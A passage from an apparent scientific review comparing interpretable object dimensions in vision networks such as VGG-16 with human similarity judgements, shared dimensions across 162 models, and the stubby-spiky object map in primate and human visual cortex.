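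Yan and colleagues also repeatedly resample the probe images and relabel the unit each time. This produces a set of candidate labels with a stated probability of including the right one, which shows the uncertainty better than a single label when several fit about equally well. But both the limits and the resampling assume that the probe images are a random sample of the images we care about. They account for having too few images from one source, but not for the choice of source, which Ramaswamy and colleagues changed. For example, resampling Pascal would not add the pool tables that ADE20k contains.

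## Dimensions inferred from similarity choices in a network and in people

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used a task from psychology to test whether a network groups images the way people do. They inferred one set of dimensions from people's judgements of which objects are alike, and another from the activations of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier that neuroscientists often compare with human vision. They used the same task and fitting method for both, so they could compare each human dimension with the network dimension most like it.

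### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. The third picture provides context, so a lion and a pigeon seem alike next to a spoon but much less so next to a tiger. The similarity of two objects is the probability that people pair them, averaged over many third objects.

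*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) explains why this task may work better than the alternatives. People use rating scales in different ways, whereas this task allows only three answers. Another common task asks people which of several objects is most like a reference object. They may compare the objects only on the reference's most prominent property. With no reference object, people have to consider all three pairs, which may lead them to consider more properties.

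The human data are 4.7 million choices among photographs of 1,854 objects, one photograph per object. The objects come from THINGS, a database that *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes as representative of the object concepts of American English. People judged less than half a percent of the about 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects.

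VGG-16 never performed the task. Mahner and colleagues computed its "choices" from the layer before the output, which has 4,096 units, after the network had set negative responses to zero. For each pair of images in a triplet, they took the dot product of the two activation vectors:

S_ij = z_i · z_j

The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining image is the odd one out. They applied this rule to 20 million random triplets, about one in 117,000 of those possible, from 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the same objects.

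Suppose the layer had only three units, which respond to a tomato with (2, 3, 0), to a cucumber with (2, 0, 2) and to a red ball with (0, 3, 1). The dot product is 9 for the tomato and the ball, 4 for the tomato and the cucumber, and 2 for the cucumber and the ball, so the cucumber is the odd one out. If the photograph of the cucumber produced the same pattern at 2.5 times the strength, its dot product with the tomato would be 10, and the ball would be the odd one out instead.

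So the network's choices depend partly on the similarity rule the researchers chose. Cosine similarity would have given the same answer in both cases. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), a survey of 162 models, uses cosine similarity to test model dimensions against human odd-one-out choices.

### Fitting the dimensions

The next step is to find a short list of weights for each object that predicts the choices. This list is the object's embedding, and each position in it is a dimension. If x_i is the embedding of object i, the model gives the probability of pairing objects i and j, when k is the third, as

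exp(x_i · x_j) / [exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k)]

The weights can't be negative. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced an earlier version of the method, explains that this allows each weight to be read as the degree to which an object has a property that influences people's choices. Most weights should also be close to zero, which reflects the idea that only a few properties matter for any one object.

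Here are some invented weights for the same three objects:

| Object | Food | Round | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cucumber | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red ball | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The dot products are 2.25 for the tomato and the cucumber, 0.75 for the tomato and the ball, and 0 for the cucumber and the ball. Their exponentials are 9.49, 2.12 and 1, which add up to 12.60. The model therefore predicts that 75% of people will pair the tomato with the cucumber, 17% the tomato with the ball, and 8% the cucumber with the ball. With these weights, people would usually leave out the ball, whereas the cucumber was the odd one out based on the activations in the first example.

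The choices alone can't determine which dimensions the embedding should have, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves every dot product, and therefore every predicted choice, unchanged. The two requirements rule out most rotations. Turning the "round" and "red" axes by 45 degrees, for instance, would give a negative weight either to round things that aren't red or to red things that aren't round. The dimensions are easy to name partly because the method favors dimensions of this kind.

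Mahner and colleagues fitted both embeddings with VICE, short for Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings. VICE estimates a bell curve for each weight instead of a single number, with a mean μ for the best estimate and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty. Let X be the full table of weights, q(X) the distribution that these bell curves describe, and p(X) the prior, which states what weights are plausible before any data come in. VICE minimises the average, over tables drawn from q, of

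(1/n) [log q(X) − log p(X)] − (1/n) Σ log p(chosen pair | triplet, X)

where the sum runs over the n choices. The first part is a penalty for departing from the prior. The second is the error in predicting the choices. With more data, the penalty counts for less.

The prior for each weight is a mixture of two bell curves centred on zero:

π · N(0, σ²_spike) + (1 − π) · N(0, σ²_slab)

The narrow "spike" pulls unimportant weights towards zero, and the wide "slab" allows large ones. A penalty that grows with the size of a weight would also shrink the important weights. VICE sets negative values to zero, both during training and in the finished embedding.

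VICE also determines how many dimensions to keep. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects each have at least a 95% probability of a weight above zero on it. Mahner and colleagues started with 150 dimensions and trained until the number remaining had not changed for 500 passes through the data, up to a maximum of 1,000 passes.

The result can depend on the random starting values, so they ran the method 32 times. To check whether a dimension reappeared, they used half of the objects to find its closest match in the other runs, then measured how strongly the two correlated on the remaining half. Using the same objects for both steps would have inflated the correlation. They kept the run with the highest average reliability.

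### Variance in similarity

The procedure gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. The network's embedding explained 84.03% of the variance in the similarity of pairs of images. The human embedding explained 82.85%, or 91.20% of what any model could explain given the noise in human choices. The human figure comes from 48 objects for which researchers had collected judgements of every triplet.

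These percentages describe variance in the similarities between images, so they are not comparable with the variance explained by a principal component, which is variance in the activations themselves. Similarity is computed as a dot product, which multiplies one activation vector by another. If the average activation vector is subtracted first, each principal component therefore contributes to the variance in similarity in proportion to the square of its own variance. Suppose a layer has one component with a variance of 10 and ten others with a variance of 1 each. The first component explains 50% of the variance in the activations, but 100 parts out of 110, or 91%, of the variance in the similarities. So an embedding could reproduce most of the similarities in VGG-16 and still miss much of the activity in the layer.

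So we can't tell from the 84.03% whether any of the 70 dimensions is a tuning dimension in Dey and colleagues' sense.

The number of dimensions also depends on the data and the method. When Muttenthaler and colleagues first applied VICE to roughly 1.5 million human choices about the same 1,854 objects, they found an average of 44 dimensions. VICE may have found more with 4.7 million choices because the extra data let it detect weaker dimensions, although the settings may also have differed. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that the earlier version of the method gave 66 dimensions for the 4.7 million choices.

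In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) chose the number of dimensions differently. They estimate how similar each pair of objects is, then approximate the table of similarities as WWᵀ, where W has no negative entries. To choose the number of dimensions, they hide some of the similarities, fit the rest with each candidate number, and keep the number that best predicts the hidden ones. They warn that if the number is too high, the extra dimensions may seem to have a clear meaning even though they only reflect noise. The 68 dimensions inferred for people and the 70 for VGG-16 therefore don't establish exactly how many properties each uses to compare objects, or that VGG-16 uses more than people do.

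No embedding can predict every choice, because people often disagree about the odd one out. In the first VICE study, the embedding predicted 63.8% of choices on new triplets. Guessing at random would have predicted about 33%, and always choosing the most popular answer for each triplet about 67.3%.

### Labels, ratings and edited images

To label the network's dimensions, Mahner and colleagues showed each one to 12 people as a grid of 30 photographs. The top row contained the images with the highest weights, and the four rows below contained images further down the ranking, at the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles. Each person could give up to five labels. Many dimensions received clear labels, such as "food", "technology", "round", "green" and "stringy". The grid covers more of the ranking than the top images alone, but it leaves out the lower two-thirds.

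The researchers labeled the human dimensions differently, by matching each one with the most similar dimension from an earlier study of human choices and reusing that dimension's label.

Two experts then rated every dimension without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed 81.86% of the time on whether a dimension was visual, semantic (about what an object is or does), mixed, or unclear. They agreed 90.00% of the time on whether it reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing interpretable. A third rater settled the disagreements. These figures aren't corrected for chance agreement, which could be high for the second question. Two raters who each answered "one concept" at random for 90% of the dimensions would agree at least 81% of the time.

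The ratings show what the images of a dimension look like to people, but not which part or property of an image produces a high weight. To study this, the researchers needed weights for images outside the original set, so they used linear regression to predict each dimension from the 4,096 activations. The predictions explained more than 75% of the variance in every dimension and more than 85% in most. Each dimension therefore corresponds fairly closely to a direction in activation space, even though the dimensions were fitted using only similarity choices. The regression made three further tests possible.

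The first used heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that traces a dimension's score back through the network to find the image regions that influence it most. In the published examples, these regions fitted the labels.

In the second test, an image generator produced pictures with the highest possible score on a chosen dimension. The researchers generated 100,000 random pictures, picked those that scored highest, and adjusted them to minimise

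−α ŷ_j − β log p(ŷ_j)

where ŷ_j is the predicted score on dimension j and p(ŷ_j) measures how strongly that dimension stands out from the others. The constants α and β balance the two aims. The finished pictures again seemed to match the labels.

The third test changed one property of a photograph at a time, which is closer to the controlled experiments on curves and shapes. The supplement to the 2024 preprint by Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, which has the same title as the published study, shows three edits: a white toilet turned black, a set of bottles made more curved, and a new background around a manhole. The scores mostly rose or fell as expected from the labels. This is the best evidence of the three tests because the object stays the same, so the effect of its colour can't be confused with the effect of a different object. But it is only a demonstration, with three photographs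 that cover a few of the 70 dimensions.

### Where the labels stop fitting

The network's dimensions had seemed to have much the same meanings as the human ones. Mahner and colleagues then compared the two embeddings directly, using each to calculate how similar every pair of objects was. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55, which means they shared about 30% of their variance.

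They also paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly. The correlations were as high as 0.80 for a few pairs and declined gradually across the rest. Even at 0.80, about a third of the variance in one dimension is unrelated to the other.

The agreement was spread over many dimensions. The researchers added network dimensions one at a time, starting with the best-matched, and recalculated the similarities each time. They needed 40 of the 70 dimensions to reach 95% of the agreement between the two embeddings, but even all 70 leave most of the variance in human similarity unexplained.

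The differences became clearer when the researchers looked for images with a high weight on one dimension of a pair and a low weight on the other. One pair seemed to be about animals. Animals consistently had high weights on the human dimension, but some had very low weights on the network's. Cages, mesh and various natural objects also had high weights on the network's dimension. In another pair, which seemed to be about string, the network's dimension included objects that aren't string-like. Mahner and colleagues suggest that it may reflect thin, curvy shapes or some other property of the image.

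The earlier checks could easily miss such errors. An image generator that maximises an "animal" score may produce only animals, even if a cage would also score highly. A heat map of a dog may correctly highlight the dog. None of these checks tests for low-scoring animals, which count against the label as much as high-scoring cages do. Both kinds of error would lower the correlation scores described in the previous section.

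The study doesn't establish why cages score highly. Photographs of animals often contain cages, so VGG-16 may have learned to associate mesh with animals. The texture of mesh may also resemble that of scales or fur. Photographs of the same animals with and without mesh, and of mesh with no animal behind it, would help distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison uses human dimensions as the standard, but a network dimension can differ from its human counterpart without being meaningless. The label "animal" is inaccurate, but "animals, cages and mesh" could accurately describe something the network represents.

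### More visual in the network, more semantic in people

Experts rated a clear majority of the human dimensions as semantic and only a few as mixed. VGG-16 had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did. So did ResNet-50, DenseNet, a version of ResNet-50 trained without labels, and CLIP, though the difference was smaller for CLIP, which learns from captions. Within VGG-16, the early layers were the most visual and the layer before the output was the least.

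The network's dimensions were also harder to interpret. Weighted by importance, the dimensions that the raters couldn't interpret made up 8.02% of the embedding for VGG-16 and 3.83% of the one for people.

Mahner and colleagues checked the visual and semantic ratings with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings and are derived from text alone. As expected, the vectors for objects' names predicted semantic dimensions better than visual ones, and this difference distinguished the two types with up to 90% accuracy for the human dimensions. The researchers also present this check as evidence that the networks are more visual than people. But in the supplement they report a "very similar semantic bias" in people and networks on this measure, after leaving out mixed and unclear dimensions. The check therefore supports the raters' judgement of individual dimensions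 better than it supports the difference between people and networks, which still depends mainly on the ratings.

A dimension in an embedding may have little effect on the choices. To measure the effects, the researchers took 10 million random triplets, removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of each choice. In the invented example above, "food" is the most relevant dimension for the triplet. Removing it lowers the probability of pairing the tomato with the cucumber from 75% to 24%, whereas removing "round" raises it to 81% and removing "red" raises it to 78%.

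The most relevant dimension was most often semantic for people and visual or mixed for VGG-16. This gap was wider than the gap in the number of dimensions of each type. In many triplets, people and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions. Given a red apple, a strawberry and a cucumber, for example, both might leave out the cucumber, the person because the other two are fruit and the network because of their colour. Counting matching choices alone would not reveal this difference.

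This test removes dimensions from the embedding, not from VGG-16, so it shows which dimensions matter for similarity choices but not which matter when VGG-16 classifies a photograph. The regression weights give a direction for each dimension, so researchers could remove those directions from the layer and measure the loss of classification accuracy, as Dey and colleagues did with the principal components of AlexNet.

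People know what the objects are, so they could compare uses or categories instead of appearances. Mahner and colleagues tested whether the instructions mattered by asking one group to focus on the object and another to focus on the whole image. After they excluded people who had answered too quickly, 622 participants remained. Agreement between the two groups was about as high as agreement within the object group.

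However, neither group had to ignore what the objects were. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used stricter instructions with 190 objects. Separate groups of people judged similarity by visible properties such as size and colour, by attributes such as function, or by where they would expect to find the objects. Comparing VGG-16 with the people who judged only visible properties would show how much of its visual bias depends on the question people were asked.

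### Reweighting the network's features

The weak match with human similarity could mean that the network lacks the information people use, or that it has the information but weights it differently. An earlier study of a similar network, VGG-19, at least partly supports the second explanation. *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jha, Peterson and Griffiths, 2023) used human similarity ratings, from 0 to 10, for every pair among 120 images of animals, and the same kind of ratings for vehicles, fruits, vegetables, furniture and a set of mixed images.

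They predicted the rating for images i and j as

(W F_i) · (W F_j)

where F_i is the list of 4,096 activations for image i and W is a matrix that reduces it to a few numbers. They adjusted W to fit the human ratings and left the network unchanged. For animals, the unmodified activations explained 58% of the variance in the ratings, and six dimensions explained 60%. Adding dimensions brought little improvement beyond 10 to 20. The other sets were harder to predict, and even 64 dimensions explained only 30% of the variance for fruits and vegetables.

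Some of these dimensions were also easy to name. After a further rotation, the main one for animals ran from non-mammals to mammals, and the main one for the mixed images ran from inanimate objects to dogs and people.

The principal components of the network's activations, which capture the most variance, usually matched human ratings less well than dimensions chosen to fit those ratings. When Jha and colleagues reweighted the first 64 components to fit the ratings for animals, the components explained 47% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 64% for the same number of chosen dimensions. The principal components did better for only one of the six sets, vegetables, and only slightly.

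The counts of six and 70 dimensions are compatible because the two studies looked for different things. Jha and colleagues looked for the part of the network's activity that predicts human ratings, usually within one type of object. Mahner and colleagues looked for dimensions that reproduce the network's own similarities across 1,854 objects. They also required weights to be non-negative, which increases the count because an axis from non-mammals to mammals, for example, must then be split into two dimensions.

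*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) provides further evidence that reweighting helps. Fitting a linear transformation to human judgements from one dataset substantially improved the networks' match with human judgements from two others. The training data and objective also affected the match, but the size and design of the network made almost no difference. Networks represented food and animals in a fairly human way but did worse with royal and sports-related objects. A network that relies mainly on appearance would be unlikely to group a crown with a throne, because they look so different.

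## Dimensions that recur across models and in visual cortex

Some of VGG-16's dimensions, such as the one that groups animals with cages and mesh, may be accidents of its design or training. One way to check is to analyse many networks in the same way and see which dimensions recur. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) did this for 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They also tested whether the recurring dimensions are easier to interpret and better at predicting brain activity and human choices than the rest.

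### Making 162 models comparable

The models include 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. The researchers showed each one 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of the 1,854 objects in THINGS, and recorded the activation vectors from the layer before the output. Comparing these vectors directly would make little sense, because the layers differ in size and no unit in one model has a natural counterpart in another. But every model can provide a table of how similar each pair of photographs is. For photographs i and j, the entry is

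S_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²)

where z_i is the activation vector for photograph i. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. A larger σ makes the table easier to rebuild from a few dimensions, but the dimensions then vary more between runs. The researchers chose σ separately for each model to balance the two, and it was usually a little under half the median distance between photographs.

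They then used symmetric non-negative matrix factorization, which looks for a matrix W with no negative entries that minimises

½ ‖S − WWᵀ‖²

Each column of W is a dimension, a list with one weight for every photograph. Dimensions from different models can be compared because they are defined over photographs rather than as directions in activation space. Each model had 50 dimensions, for a total of 8,100.

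### The universality score

For a dimension w from one model and a dimension v from another, the agreement is the squared cosine similarity:

s = (w · v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²)

For each pair of models, an algorithm matches the 50 dimensions of one model one to one with those of the other to maximize total agreement. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 models, corrected for chance.

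An example with photographs of a dog, a cat, a car and a cup shows why a correction is necessary. A dimension in one model gives them weights (3, 2, 0, 0), and a dimension in another gives them (2, 3, 0, 0). Their agreement is 0.85, and both seem to be about animals. But a dimension that gives every photograph the same weight, (1, 1, 1, 1), still has an agreement of 0.48 with the first, because the weights are never negative and so can't cancel out.

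The researchers therefore shuffled the order of the photographs in the other model 1,000 times and repeated the matching each time. If a is the agreement that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected agreement is

s_adj = (s − a) / (1 − a)

with negative values set to zero. Shuffling (1, 1, 1, 1) leaves it unchanged, so a is also 0.48 and the corrected agreement is zero.

The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54 and averaged 0.196. Repeated factorizations of the same model had a median agreement of only 0.84, so the highest score is about 64% of the realistic maximum. The average was 0.030 for random noise, 0.031 for dimensions computed from the photographs' pixels and 0.047 for networks with random weights. Trained models share something that the pixels alone don't provide, but no dimension came close to recurring fully in every model.

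The scores were fairly stable. Using cluttered scenes from another image set, ObjectNet, gave a similar ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.81), as did comparing each model only with models from other architectural families (0.83).

A dimension can score low even when other models contain the same information. Suppose one model has an "animal" dimension that gives equal weight to 100 photographs of dogs and 100 of other animals, while a second model has a separate dimension for each group. Adding the second model's two dimensions reproduces the "animal" dimension exactly, but neither one alone agrees with it by more than 0.5 before correction. The researchers accepted this limitation because a looser measure couldn't distinguish a true counterpart from a combination of weakly related dimensions.

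Unstable factorization could also lower the score. Across the 8,100 dimensions, agreement between repeated runs on the same model ranged from 0.23 to 0.995. A dimension that changes from run to run is unlikely to recur in other models, so some dimensions that look specific to one model may be artifacts of the factorization.

### Content of the shared dimensions

To find out what the dimensions represent, the researchers grouped similar ones and chose 1,059 representatives. Online participants saw the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension, at most one per object, and decided whether they shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither. The researchers analyzed responses from the 432 of 570 participants who passed an attention check.

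The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. The most universal dimensions were mainly conceptual, with a majority answer of "concept" or "both" for 80%. One groups close-up photographs of prepared food (score 0.30), and another groups green plants (0.29). A dimension with a score of 0.15 groups dials, wheels and other round objects, and raters considered their shared property visual. All ten raters found nothing in common for a dimension with a score of 0.01.

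Individual answers were less reliable than these totals suggest. A typical rater agreed with the majority on 67% of the dimensions, and two random halves of the raters reached the same majority answer only 57% of the time. Raters also saw only the photographs with the highest weights, so they could miss errors like the one in VGG-16's "animal" dimension.

A second measure uses all the photographs and needs no raters. It is the share of a dimension's variance that object category explains:

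η² = (variation between the category averages) / (total variation)

This is the ratio from the first section, applied to a single dimension with category as the attribute. The ratio's correlation with universality was 0.63. Differences between categories made up about 78% of the variance in the most universal tenth of the dimensions and about 29% in the least universal tenth. Chance alone would give about 8%, since there are only 12 photographs per category.

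But a high η² doesn't show that a dimension is conceptual. Photographs of bananas share a shape and a colour as well as a concept, so a dimension that responded to yellow curved shapes would also have a high η².

The researchers addressed this by predicting each dimension from word vectors for the objects' names and, separately, from simple image statistics such as brightness, colour and edges. The better the word vectors predicted a dimension, the more universal it tended to be, with a correlation of 0.62. For the image statistics, the correlation was zero. This makes it unlikely that colour or brightness explains the shared dimensions. However, the image statistics don't measure an object's overall shape, such as how round it is or whether it has long limbs, so shape could still account for some of what appears conceptual. The comparison also somewhat favours the word vectors, because the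 researchers used them to predict only the average weight for each category, but used the image statistics to predict the weight of every photograph.

Descriptions written by three language models gave a less one-sided result. Universality correlated with both how conceptual the descriptions were (0.64) and how visual they were (0.40). The shared dimensions may therefore be easier to describe in both conceptual and visual terms.

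The layer before the output may favour concepts because most of the models use it to distinguish categories. When the researchers repeated the analysis a tenth of the way through each network, raters called only 3% of the dimensions purely conceptual and another 14% a mixture. Universal dimensions were still easier to interpret than the others. The link between universality and interpretability therefore seems more general than the link between universality and concepts, which grew stronger towards the output.

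### Shared dimensions are no more important

How widely a dimension recurs across models (its universality) was almost uncorrelated with how much it matters within its own model. The researchers measured the latter by removing each dimension from W and calculating how much worse WWᵀ then matched the model's similarities. The correlation between this drop in fit and universality was 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions and 0.08 within a typical model.

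A list of the shared dimensions would therefore be a poor summary of any one model. The dimensions that raters couldn't interpret account for about as much of the model's similarity structure as those they could. This is a problem for attempts to explain a layer through easily named dimensions, because those dimensions tended to recur in other models, and recurrence barely predicted importance.

As in the test on VGG-16, the researchers didn't remove anything from the networks themselves, so the shared dimensions could still matter more for classification.

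### Architecture, training task and training images

If universality depended on a particular design, models with that design should score higher. The researchers averaged each model's 50 scores and compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. The p-values below are corrected for the number of comparisons.

| What differed | Models | Estimated effect on universality | p |
|---|---|---|---|
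| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | 7% of the variance between models | 0.33 |
| Type of visual task | 23 networks from the Taskonomy project | 60% of the variance | below 0.001 |
| Learning from images, captions or both | 9 transformers | 38% of the variance | 0.43 |
| Contrastive or other learning without labels | 10 ResNet-50 networks | 1.76 standard deviations | 0.065 |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 models in matched groups | 0.18 standard deviations | above 0.99 |

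The researchers conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. Neither a model's number of parameters nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted it. The evidence that architecture doesn't account for it is fairly good, because the comparison covers 64 models and the estimated effect is small. The evidence is weaker for the training task, because two of the comparisons have large estimated effects but only nine or ten models, too few to rule out a real difference.

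The one significant effect also concerns the task, and it appears among the Taskonomy networks, which share a design and a set of training images but each learned a different task. The networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on tasks such as removing noise had the least universal. All of them scored low compared with the other models, and the researchers attribute this to the networks' narrow training.

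The choice of training images seems to matter when it is extreme. Among four otherwise matched networks, the one trained only on faces had an average score of 0.056, compared with 0.106 for the one trained on ImageNet. The training sets also differed in size, so image variety may not be the only cause.

The last comparison tested nine models with and without extra training to make their similarities more like human ones. Universality rose in eight of them, and the average across all nine rose from 0.203 to 0.258. Training can therefore affect universality, even if no single choice explains most of the differences among the 162 models.

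### Predicting monkey neurons and human choices

Other researchers had shown the same 22,248 photographs to two macaques while recording from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. Mahner, Roth and colleagues kept the 298 recording sites with reliable responses. For each model, they predicted the response at every site from a weighted sum of the 50 dimensions and tested the predictions on photographs they had not used to fit the weights.

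Across the 162 models, a model's average universality had a correlation of 0.74 with how well it predicted IT activity. The predictions themselves had an average correlation of only about 0.36 with the recorded responses, while noise in the recordings limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.7 to 0.8.

The result for human choices was similar. The researchers used each model's dimensions to predict which item people had picked as the odd one out in about 4.6 million triplets. Across models, universality correlated at 0.76 with the share of correct predictions.

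Models differ in many ways, so the researchers also compared dimensions within each model. They split the 50 dimensions into the 25 most universal and the 25 least universal. The more universal half predicted IT activity better. It also predicted 42% of human choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The difference is consistent, but 42% is still far below the practical limit of about 67% given in the previous section.

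Universality may predict brain activity only because universal dimensions follow object categories. Removing the effect of each model's average η² left universality's correlation with IT almost unchanged, at 0.76, but reduced its correlation with human choices to 0.58. This adjusts for category only at the level of whole models. The researchers also tried to measure universality within single categories, but the scores were no better than chance, probably because 12 photographs are too few.

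Untrained networks complicate the interpretation because, even with random weights, they produce partly similar dimensions from the same photographs. When they were compared only with each other, their average universality was 0.223, slightly above the average for trained models. Their universality was unrelated to how well they predicted IT activity, but it had a correlation of 0.67 with how well they predicted human choices, even though those predictions were barely better than guessing. The monkey data are therefore stronger evidence than the human choices that recurring dimensions capture something that training adds.

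### Recurring principal components

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had asked a similar question using principal components and human brain scans. They analysed more than 200,000 components from layers throughout several sets of networks. One set differed only in its random starting weights, another in architecture and a third in training task. Their score for a component d is

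universality(d) = median(r₁, r₂, …, r_m)

where r₁ is the correlation between the component's actual scores and those predicted from the first of the m other networks, and so on. The prediction can combine any of the other network's units. If another network splits "animal" into two dimensions, this score can still be close to 1, whereas one-to-one matching would penalise the split.

They measured similarity to the brain by predicting each component from the brain activity of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs. Most components scored close to zero on both similarity to the brain and recurrence across networks, and a small group scored high on both. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.68 in the three sets of trained networks. Hardly any components matched the brain well without also recurring across networks.

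Components with more variance tend to be more universal, and they may also be easier to predict from any source. When Chen and Bonner controlled for a component's rank by variance, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40, so variance explains much of the relationship, but apparently not all of it.

The two studies started from different sets of dimensions, which may explain why Chen and Bonner found a link between universality and variance while the survey of 162 models found none between universality and importance. Chen and Bonner kept every principal component, including thousands with very little variance, most of which were not shared. The survey kept only 50 dimensions per model, chosen to reproduce the model's similarities, so it had already left out most of the minor variation. Within those 50, importance may not vary with universality.

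Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its ten, or even five, most universal components and compared the similarities between its responses to different photographs with those in visual cortex. The match didn't get worse, and in trained networks it improved slightly. Similarity-based measures give extra weight to high-variance components, as the previous section explained, so removing thousands of minor ones should change little, and the result doesn't show that ten components are enough to describe visual cortex. Repeating the comparison with the ten highest-variance components, whether or not they recur, would show how much universality itself contributes.

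### A map of object space in monkeys

Neither study named its shared dimensions in a way that would let each be tested separately in the brain. Bao, She and colleagues (2020) had already done this with two principal components of AlexNet, in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*. Some areas of IT cortex were known to respond most to faces, bodies or scenes, but large parts of it had no known specialty, and they looked for a principle that would cover both.

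In "A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex", Bao and colleagues used 51 objects from six categories, each seen from 24 angles, for a total of 1,224 images. They passed the images through AlexNet and applied PCA to the responses in fc6, its first fully connected layer. They interpreted the first component as running from animate to inanimate and the second as running from stubby to spiky. A stubby object is compact, like a ball, and a spiky one has thin parts that stick out, like a spider or a chair with long legs.

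The next step was to relate individual neurons to these components. If p₁, p₂ and so on are an object's scores on the components, the model of a neuron's response is

c + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where c is a constant and the weights w give the neuron's preferred axis. A neuron with a large positive w₂, for instance, responds more the further an object lies towards one end of the second component.

Neurons with similar values of w₁ and w₂ turned out to lie close together in the brain. They formed four networks of areas, one for each combination of the two attributes:

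| | Stubby | Spiky |
|---|---|---|
| **Animate** | the known face areas | the known body areas |
| **Inanimate** | a network for compact objects | a network for objects with protruding parts |

The same arrangement appeared at three successive stages of IT, and responses depended less on viewing angle at each later stage. Bao and colleagues used the responses of neurons in all four networks to roughly reconstruct the objects the monkeys had seen.

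After the researchers had placed three of the networks in the map's plane, one corner was still empty, so they searched for an area that preferred compact inanimate objects and found one. Bao told Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson* that Bao knew of no earlier case in which a deep network had correctly predicted an unknown feature of the brain. A correct prediction is much stronger evidence than labels that fit data already collected.

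*A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* applies the same two components to another mammal, using 1,593 images of objects. The components are useful coordinates in this species too, since different neurons in its visual system preferred different sectors of the plane, including the one that contains faces.

None of this shows that "stubby to spiky" is the right name for the second coordinate, because the equation for a neuron's response would predict the same responses whatever we called the components. The four clusters don't determine the axes either. Turning both axes by 45 degrees would describe the plane equally well, with one axis running from faces to spiky objects and the other from bodies to compact ones. PCA chooses its axes based on the variance in AlexNet's responses to these particular images, so a different selection of objects could give different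 axes.

### Separating shape from category

The most obvious alternative to the label "stubby to spiky" is "faces to bodies". Faces are compact and bodies have limbs, so the two labels predict nearly the same scores for images of animate objects.

Two hypothetical components illustrate how much this matters. One scores bodies +1, faces −1 and other objects 0, regardless of shape. The other scores anything spiky +1 and anything stubby −1, regardless of category. We test them on two sets of images, each with equal numbers of faces, bodies, stubby objects and spiky objects. In the first set, all faces are stubby and all bodies are spiky. In the second, half of the faces are spiky, such as the head of an antelope with long horns, and half of the bodies are stubby, such as a penguin's.

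| Component | Image set | Variance explained by spikiness | Variance explained by "face, body or other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces against bodies | Correlated | 50% | 100% |
| Faces against bodies | Separated | 0% | 100% |
| Stubby against spiky | Correlated | 100% | 50% |
| Stubby against spiky | Separated | 100% | 0% |

With the first set, the wrong label explains half of the variance overall and all of it among the animate images. Real responses are noisy and mix several attributes, so no label reaches 100% and a wrong one can easily look good enough. More images of the same kind would not help, because only the second set breaks the link between shape and category.

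Coggan and Tong (2023), in *Spikiness and animacy as potential organizing principles of human ventral visual cortex*, looked in people for the map found in monkeys. They showed Bao and colleagues' images to volunteers in a brain scanner, along with standard images of faces, bodies and houses. Large parts of the corresponding human region responded to differences in spikiness and animacy, but the responses didn't form a clear series of complete maps, and these preferences overlapped heavily with preferences for categories. The study also newly found that spikiness distinguished parts of the cortex that prefers scenes. Coggan and Tong still consider spikiness a promising principle, but their study couldn't fully separate it from category because they used the original objects.

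Yargholi and Op de Beeck (2023) designed images for that purpose. Their faces and bodies varied in aspect ratio, a measure of how stubby or spiky an outline is, so that neither category had a typical shape. In human brain scans, responses differed between animate and inanimate images, and responses to faces and bodies formed separate clusters, but the researchers found no arrangement by aspect ratio. For the human brain, this result favours "faces to bodies" over "stubby to spiky".

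The human result is weaker evidence about the monkey map. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* compares monkeys and people within one 25-dimensional space of features taken from deep networks, and reports significant differences in how their high-level visual areas are organised. The human result also can't show what AlexNet's second component represents. Au, Chun and Xu note in *Spiky and Stubby Objects in Human Visual Perception* that the stubby-spiky distinction does appear in networks trained to classify objects, as it does in macaques, so the label could be right for AlexNet and for monkeys but wrong for people.

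### Newer tests with people

More recent experiments strengthen the evidence for a spikiness dimension in the human brain. *The coding of spiky objects in human occipitotemporal and posterior parietal cortices* describes three areas that respond more to spiky objects than to stubby ones. The same areas respond more to the spikier animal in a pair, such as a crane compared with a penguin. Both birds are shown with their whole bodies, so a difference between faces and bodies can't explain the stronger response.

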